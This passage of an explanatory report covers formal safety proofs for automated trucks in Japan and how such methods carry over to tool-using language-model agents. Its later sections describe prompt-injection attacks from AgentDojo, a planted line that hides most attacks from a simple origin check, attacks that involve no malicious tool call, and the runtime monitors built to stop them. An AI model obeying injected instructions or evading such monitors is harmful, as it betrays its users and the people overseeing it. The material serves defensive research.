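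That company is Imiron, founded in Tokyo on 20 August 2024. Imiron's *Logic && Intelligence* confirms that the company grew out of the START grant and that its founders came from ERATO MMSD. Hasuo is a founder and director, and Masakazu Adachi runs it. Imiron raised 60 million yen in December 2024 and another 140 million in June 2026, in a round led by DG Daiwa Ventures, according to Washinmura's *Imiron, Developer of Infrastructure to Ensure Safety for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

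Imiron's main product is SpecForge, which it announced in June 2025 for release in July. The *SpecForge User Guide* describes it as an AI-powered tool for writing formal specifications. Engineers write these in Lilo, a language for describing how systems behave over time, and can use SpecForge from Python or the code editor VS Code. Large language models help write the specifications, a task Hasuo had earlier proposed leaving to specialists.

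The company also continues the research. In February 2026 it published an article on temporal logics in which a pattern can depend on values in the data. The ISO 34502 formulas did not support this.

Imiron names Toyota and the truck company T2 as organisations that trust it, but does not explain what Toyota uses. Hasuo's 2024 slides also list Toyota, Mitsubishi Electric and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries as partners in work on formal specifications. The clearest saving in those slides is in choosing the settings for a power plant's gas turbine, which took experts seven working days by hand. The team's software took three hours and found better settings.

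### Proofs for driverless trucks

The best-documented attempt to use the project's driving rules commercially is by T2, a company that wants to run driverless trucks on expressways between the Tokyo and Osaka regions, with human drivers taking over at hubs near the interchanges. T2 (2026) told Japan's Digital Agency that it began a commercial service in July 2025 at Level 2, where a driver remains responsible, and plans to move to Level 4 starting in fiscal 2027.

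In August 2025, T2 and Imiron started a joint project to support the application for Level 4 approval. T2 (2025) says it must condense enormous amounts of driving data into a short, logical account of why its trucks are safe. It contrasts this approach with the traditional argument that a vehicle has driven 10 million kilometres without an accident. At 95 percent confidence, that record shows only that the accident rate is below about one in 3.3 million kilometres.

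T2 supplies the routes and traffic scenarios. Imiron turns them into formal rules, proves the rules safe and arranges the argument so that others can follow it. The work is based on goal-aware RSS, the extension behind the pull-over rule. The companies mention merging and branching around toll gates as a suitable case. In June 2026, a T2 truck became the first self-driving truck in Japan to pass through a toll gate automatically, according to Washinmura's *T2 Achieves Japan's First Automated Toll Gate Passage by Autonomous Truck* (2026). That was a driving test and does not show that the truck followed a proved rule.

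An expressway route suits the method because its scenarios are known in advance. In NII Today, Hasuo estimated that either a fixed route or expressway driving would probably require hundreds of scenarios, which at the current pace means hundreds of person-months of work.

The parameters also have to fit a truck. T2's ten-tonne vehicles drive at up to 80 km/h. At that speed, the car parameters give an RSS distance of 36 metres, but if a loaded truck can brake comfortably at only 4 m/s² instead of 6, the distance rises to 63 metres. The parameters also depend on the load, which T2 increased in steps from 30 to 100 percent during its trials.

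Each truck carries 12 cameras, 3 laser scanners and 10 radars, with separate software for perception and planning. This gives a monitor several sources to compare. However, none of Imiron's listed tasks covers perception accuracy, so T2 needs other evidence for that part of its safety case. T2's March 2026 presentation to the Digital Agency does not mention the proofs, and there is no public evidence so far that regulators have approved a truck because of them.

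There is also no public evidence that any production car uses the project's methods. Mazda's planner was a research prototype. JST reports that several companies apply RSS in products, but this refers to RSS in general, not the goal-aware version or the project's proof system.

### Rules for AI in vehicles

Developers might be able to use such proofs when following two recent ISO documents. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, specifically dangerous behaviour caused by faults in an AI component or by inadequate outputs. Developers following it derive safety requirements for the component, control the quality of its data and build an argument from the evidence. ISO/TS 5083, from April 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of complete automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4.

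Neither document requires a formal proof. A company could use one to support the claim that its driving rules prevent collisions, but it would still need data on how well its networks recognise other road users. The Waterloo template fits ISO/PAS 8800 particularly well, because both trace a requirement on a learned component back to the safety of the vehicle.

The Japanese transport ministry's 2018 safety guidelines aim for no foreseeable and preventable injuries or deaths, the same goal as the carmakers' framework behind ISO 34502. Since April 2023, the Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless Level 4 operation with a permit, and the vehicle needs separate approval. A theorem can help an applicant explain which accidents its vehicle will prevent and under what assumptions. The regulator then has to judge whether those assumptions, including those about perception, are realistic on the vehicle's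 route.

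## What carries over to open-ended AI

The driving proofs needed a short definition of harm, known dynamics, trusted measurements, a simple safe fallback, and rules that bind everyone on the road. A general-purpose AI agent has some of these only in part. Such an agent is usually a large language model that acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software to read a file, run a program or send a message. For example, a consultant might give an agent access to files and e-mail and ask it to tidy a project folder and send the final report to a client.

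| Ingredient | Car following another car | Agent that edits files and sends e-mail |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | the two cars touch | no short definition, only substitutes such as "no deletion without approval" |
| Dynamics | equations for speed and braking | exact for files, unknown for the people who read the e-mail |
| Measurements | gap and speeds from sensors | a log of tool calls, parts of which an attacker can influence |
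| Fallback | brake | stop and restore the files, but nothing recalls a sent message |
| Rules for others | every driver keeps the RSS rules | none that an attacker will keep |

### Harm and dynamics

The consultant's agent could do harm by losing work, leaking a secret or telling the client something false. Whether a message does harm depends on who reads it and what that person does next. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes the same difficulty for a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. A formal version of that requirement would need a very detailed model of the world, and people would still disagree about borderline cases.

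Developers can substitute a condition that a computer can check, such as "the agent never runs a delete command without approval". But the agent can still destroy a document by saving an empty one over it. Dalrymple and colleagues relate such failures to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure which tracks a goal in normal conditions may stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measure.

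Driving researchers could also start from existing traffic law. *SpecGuard* (2026), a study of chatbot attacks that unfold over several turns, notes that most work on formalising rules assumes the rules already exist. For safe dialogue, developers have to write them from scratch. Rules that are too broad penalise harmless conversations about sensitive topics, while rules that are too narrow miss attacks made up of innocent-looking turns.

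Files behave more simply than cars. If a program writes text to a file and nothing else changes the file, the next program to read it gets exactly that text. Researchers can state this as a contract with a precondition and a postcondition, as in a Hoare triple. Sending an e-mail has an equally simple contract until the mail server accepts the message. After that, the outcome depends on people, and nobody has equations that describe their behavior.

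### Measurements that an attacker can influence

A monitor for an agent relies on a log of its tool calls. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing logs contain enough information for this. They checked recorded runs from public security benchmarks with MonPoly, a monitoring tool for temporal logic. Their five general rules required approval before risky kinds of action, such as deleting something, making a payment or sending data out.

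In AgentDojo, a benchmark where attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads, the rules flagged 70 percent of the successful attacks but also 29 percent of the harmless runs. In its banking tasks, they flagged 97 percent of the successful attacks but also 79 percent of the harmless runs, because ordinary banking involves moving money too.

Kekatos and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the logs. AgentDojo records no approvals, so the condition "someone approved this earlier" was never true, and the rules fired at every action of a risky kind. A distance rule would behave similarly in a car that could detect other vehicles but not measure the gap to them.

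More specific rules worked better where the log recorded where a value came from, such as a payee's account number. But an attacker could plant one line of text that hid 94 to 99 percent of the runs a simple origin check would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues closed this gap by tying each value to the lookup that produced it. For the consultant's agent, the monitor should likewise take the client's address from the contact list, not from a message the agent has read. Automated driving seldom has this problem because, although a car's sensors make mistakes, other drivers do not normally forge their data.

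### Stopping, restoring and sending

For the files, one can write a rule in the same form as an RSS rule:

{a backup holds every file as it was at the start}  stop; restore  {every file is as it was at the start}

For an agent that edits files, the condition is that an intact backup of each file exists in a place the agent cannot change, and the proper response is to stop the agent and restore the files. In a simplex architecture, the decision module would let the agent edit a file only while this condition holds. The agent could remain a black box. Unlike a car, it can be stopped immediately, because the system can refuse its next tool call. Restoring the files discards good edits along with bad ones, and it does not help a colleague who has already copied a wrong figure from one of them.

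E-mail has no such rule. Once a confidential document has reached the wrong person, no program can bring about the postcondition "nobody outside the company has the document", so the check must come before the message is sent. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) similarly mention in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that their monitor can hide a tool's result from an agent, but that this does not undo what the tool did.

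An outbox that holds every message for ten minutes would make sending reversible for that long, provided somebody notices the mistake in time. The better the fallback, the less complete the definition of harm has to be. A person who finds damaged files the next day can restore them from the backup even if no rule anticipated the damage, whereas the rules for e-mail have to cover the harm in advance.

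### Rules that bind others

In NII Today, Hasuo called RSS a convenient framework for laws, insurance and industry standards because its rules apply to every driver. The consultant's agent and the people who write to it have not agreed on comparable rules, and some of those people may be trying to misuse it.

ContrAgent, a system built by Xiao and colleagues, separates what an agent must do from what it may assume about its surroundings, as the Hoare quintuple does for a car. For example, the agent guarantees that refunds stay within the authorised limit, and it may assume that another service supplies valid authorisation data. If something goes wrong, the log shows which side failed. Knowing this helps settle responsibility between services that one company controls, but it offers little protection against an anonymous attacker, so the most useful guarantees are those that hold even when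 the incoming text is hostile.

When the National Institute of Informatics announced the ISO 34502 formulas in April 2024, Hasuo said that generative AI faces the same issue of social trust as automated driving. Both must prove safe enough for society to accept them, and the requirements on them act as contracts with society. He gave this as a reason to state requirements mathematically, but did not claim that the project's proofs apply to general-purpose AI.

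### Enforcing rules while an agent runs

Several groups have built software that checks each action of a language-model agent before it happens. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language in which a rule names an event, one or more conditions and a response. A rule for the consultant's agent could look like this:

```
rule @check_mail
trigger SendEmail
check contains_sensitive_info
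enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before sending each e-mail, the software checks for sensitive information and, if it finds any, asks the user whether to go ahead. It can also respond by stopping, carrying out a fixed action, or having the language model reconsider. The rule is short because the difficult part, deciding what counts as sensitive, is left to `contains_sensitive_info`, a Python function that somebody has to write.

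Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules in three areas. The rules caught more than 90 percent of unsafe executions by an agent that writes and runs code. They also stopped a simulated household robot from carrying out any of the hazardous tasks in the test, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 59 to 54 percent.

The third area was driving, with Apollo, which combines neural networks and handwritten code. The car had broken the law in eight scenarios, and with rules adapted from earlier work it obeyed the law in all eight. One of these rules changes the planner's settings when the vehicle ahead is less than 10 metres away, but at 50 km/h the RSS distance is 21 metres with the parameters used for ISO 34502. AgentSpec makes a system follow a rule, but it does not prove that following the rule prevents collisions.

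Later systems can also express the order of actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which lets a developer require that an agent identify a customer before it opens an order, and that the order belong to that customer. A solver checks each proposed tool call against such rules. If the call breaks one, Agent-C makes the language model generate a new call. ContrAgent uses a form of linear temporal logic for finite sequences of actions and turns each formula into a small state machine that tracks the agent's progress.

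Blocking an action can leave an agent stuck, much as the original RSS rules could keep a car safe in Lane 1 without getting it to the shoulder. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking a plan before the agent starts. The language model writes the plan as a small program with branches. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then checks that every tool call meets its precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path obeys the rules.

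In one example, a plan to cancel a flight booking checks whether the customer booked less than 24 hours ago, but not whether any flight has already taken place. The verifier rejects the plan before the agent acts on the booking. A plan can also include steps required later, such as reading a file back after writing it, which a monitor that looks only at past actions cannot ensure. Because the agent may deviate from its plan, Soteria also checks each call as it happens.

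The table compares agents without and with enforcement. Each group measured compliance and success in its own way, so the rows can't be compared with each other.

| System and test | Model | Compliance without and with enforcement | Success without and with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, retail and airline service | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77%, 100% | 72%, 75% |
| Agent-C, the same tasks | GPT-5 | 84%, 100% | 66%, 71% |
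| ContrAgent, seven kinds of customer service | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32%, 98% | 91%, 90% |
| Soteria, airline service | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82%, 100% | 52%, 88% |
| Soteria, retail service | Claude Opus 4.6 | 88%, 100% | 47%, 90% |
| Soteria, files, terminal and documents | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56%, 100% | 12%, 19% |

Compliance of 100 percent is not very surprising, because the software blocks every call that would break one of its formulas, and the test counts violations of the same formulas. Like the perfect recall of the intersection rule for cars, the result mainly confirms that the software works. The success rates are more informative, because they show that an agent can still be useful when the formulas are enforced.

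The last row is closest to the consultant's agent and has the weakest results. Without enforcement, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30 percent of these tasks, but only 12 percent within the rules. With Soteria, it completed 19 percent, all within the rules. Across the four models He and colleagues tested with Soteria, success on these tasks ranged from 9 to 19 percent. Newer models would probably complete more.

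Some harms involve no forbidden tool call. When Xiao and colleagues replayed AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, ContrAgent reduced the attacks' success rate from 48 to 11 percent. Of the attacks it missed across 22 models, 82 percent involved no malicious tool call, for instance because the harm was in the agent's written answer. The rest led the agent to make calls with legitimate values. An e-mail that goes to the right client but contains a false statement would pass in the same way.

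### Who writes the rules

People wrote or corrected the rules in all these systems. Kamath and colleagues expect developers to write the rules, though they found that leading language models can translate English policies into their notation. In ContrAgent, a language model drafts formulas from policy documents, and the software translates the formulas back into English for people to review.

He and colleagues also started from a model's drafts and went through each policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. When they later audited the formulas, they still had to correct some and add missing ones. The work was manageable because airlines and shops already have written policies, but the consultant has probably never written down which facts each client may know.

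Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, write AgentSpec rules. For the household robot, the rules had a precision of 96 percent and a recall of 71 percent, so they missed more than a quarter of the dangerous cases. One rule banned all pouring, including harmless acts such as watering a plant. For driving, o1's rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. One rule for fog or rain limited the car's speed only in the fast lane, and another made the car stop abruptly for any obstacle within five metres. Newer models may write better rules, but someone must still catch the ones that look plausible and are wrong.

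### Searching for failures in language models

Automated testing of language models resembles falsification. Dalrymple and colleagues describe black-box fuzzing, in which a tool gives a system an input, observes the response and uses it to choose a more troublesome input. This is a form of automated red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults). A more informed version also examines the system's internal states, as FalsifAI does with a controller's neurons.

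An AI agent's inputs are much harder to describe than a car's. A falsification tool can describe 30 seconds of driving with ten numbers, whereas an agent may receive text of any length from its user, a web page or an e-mail. Falsification also relies on the same input always giving the same output. A language model may respond differently to the same input each time, so a single safe run is weaker evidence that the input is safe.

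The greatest difference is that rules for agents often have no natural counterpart to robustness. A refund limit of 42 dollars does have one, because a refund of 40 dollars leaves a margin of 2 that a search can work to reduce. But an e-mail either breaks the rule "never send the report to a stranger" or doesn't, so the search gets no sign that it is getting closer to a violation. A tester could guide the search by having a second language model rate how harmful each response is, but those ratings can be wrong or change from one run to the next.

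*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) offers another possible measure, the probability that an agent will stay safe. It is designed for monitoring, but a search could in principle look for inputs that lower this probability. Experts define the unsafe states and the facts that matter. The software then counts how often recorded runs move from one combination of facts to another. In 184 recorded moves from "stove off, agent in the kitchen", for example, the agent turned the stove on 31 times, which gives a probability of 17 percent. The software chains these probabilities together to estimate the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If the estimate is 0.86 and the required minimum is 0.9, it warns the agent.

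In household tasks, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent, and the agent still completed about 80 percent as many tasks as before. The ProbGuard researchers also tested ProbGuard on Apollo and compared it with REDriver, a monitor that uses the robustness of STL formulas. With both monitors at their middle settings, ProbGuard warned 23 seconds before one collision and REDriver 1.2 seconds before it, although the settings are not equivalent. ProbGuard's driving estimates had no formal guarantee because 30 recorded runs per scenario were far too few.

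As with cars, failing to find unsafe behavior in an AI system does little to prove that it is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Attackers deliberately choose inputs to cause failures, so a low failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence of a low rate under attack.

### Guaranteed safe AI

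Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that tests alone cannot justify confidence in very capable AI. They propose "guaranteed safe AI", which has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

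These correspond to the model M, the specification φ and the proof in ordinary formal verification, but the ambition is much larger, with examples ranging from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. One example is an automated car, where the specification is a set of driving rules and the world model is a collection of traffic scenarios. If a monitor detects that the world model no longer fits, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of safety rules. The fallback for Mazda's planner has much the same structure.

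The paper ranks possible verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Black-box fuzzing ranks at level 4, and strong guarantees begin at level 8. A proved RSS rule would reach at least level 9, although its specification covers only collisions and its world model includes only a few vehicles.

Soteria has the same three components on a small scale. The tool contracts serve as its world model, the policy formulas as its specification and Dafny as its verifier. Its proofs are reliable only if the contracts describe the tools correctly, so Soteria stops the run if a tool's result contradicts its contract.

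### Whether the world model and specification are feasible

The case against guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can supply an adequate world model or specification for open-ended tasks, and that the verifier is the easier part. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss and respond to both difficulties.

They answer that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls quickly as n grows. With an ε of 0.001, it is about 90 percent over 100 steps and 37 percent over 1,000. Someone also has to justify the value of ε.

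They also suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours instead of a precise prediction. The intersection proof does this by tracking the fastest and slowest possible versions of the oncoming car. This works because physics keeps the two versions fairly close together, but the possible reactions to an e-mail range so widely that a proof covering all of them might require the agent to send nothing.

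Another reply is that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a model that exists only inside a neural network does not help a verifier much unless people can extract and check it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret.

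They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal specification of what a system should do. That is a fair answer to somebody who prefers another formal method, but it does not make the task easier. More practically, they suggest specifying the safety of a whole system when its parts are too hard to specify, since engineers can define a collision, for example, but not correct recognition of a pedestrian. They also suggest starting with narrow goals, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot produce certain pathogens.

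The consultant could likewise write a specification that software can enforce, such as "The agent changes files only in this folder, and sends e-mail only to this address and only after I approve the text." This rule is more precise because the consultant makes the hardest decision, which is whether to approve each message.

### What cheaper proofs change

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues saw the specialist labour of writing proofs as a major obstacle and expected AI to take over much of it. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics. People do not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because they can rely on the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code.

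For driving, this could greatly reduce the work that Hasuo estimated at about one person-month per complex scenario. For agents, this makes it practical to verify a new plan for every request. With GPT-5.4 mini as the planner, Soteria obtained verified plans at 65 of 68 planning steps in the airline tasks, with at most eight retries per step.

A prover still needs a statement to prove. In mathematics, the conjecture usually exists before the search for a proof begins, and experts agree on what it means. An AI system may find a correct proof within seconds that the consultant's agent never runs a delete command, but the agent can still overwrite the report with an empty file. The proof checker would accept the proof because it checks it against the statement, not against what the consultant wanted.

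Mathematicians can also test a formal statement by its consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues describe using this test to train systems to translate English into logic. If a translated theorem has a proof and helps to prove the same further results as the original, the translation is probably right. An instruction like "Do not embarrass the client" has no established results against which to test a translation.

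AI can still help people work out what they mean. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that it suggest and criticise specifications, and generate cases in which two candidate specifications give different answers, as STL Debugger does for traffic formulas. If the consultant were shown a plan that deletes no files but erases their contents, they would see at once that the rule needs changing.
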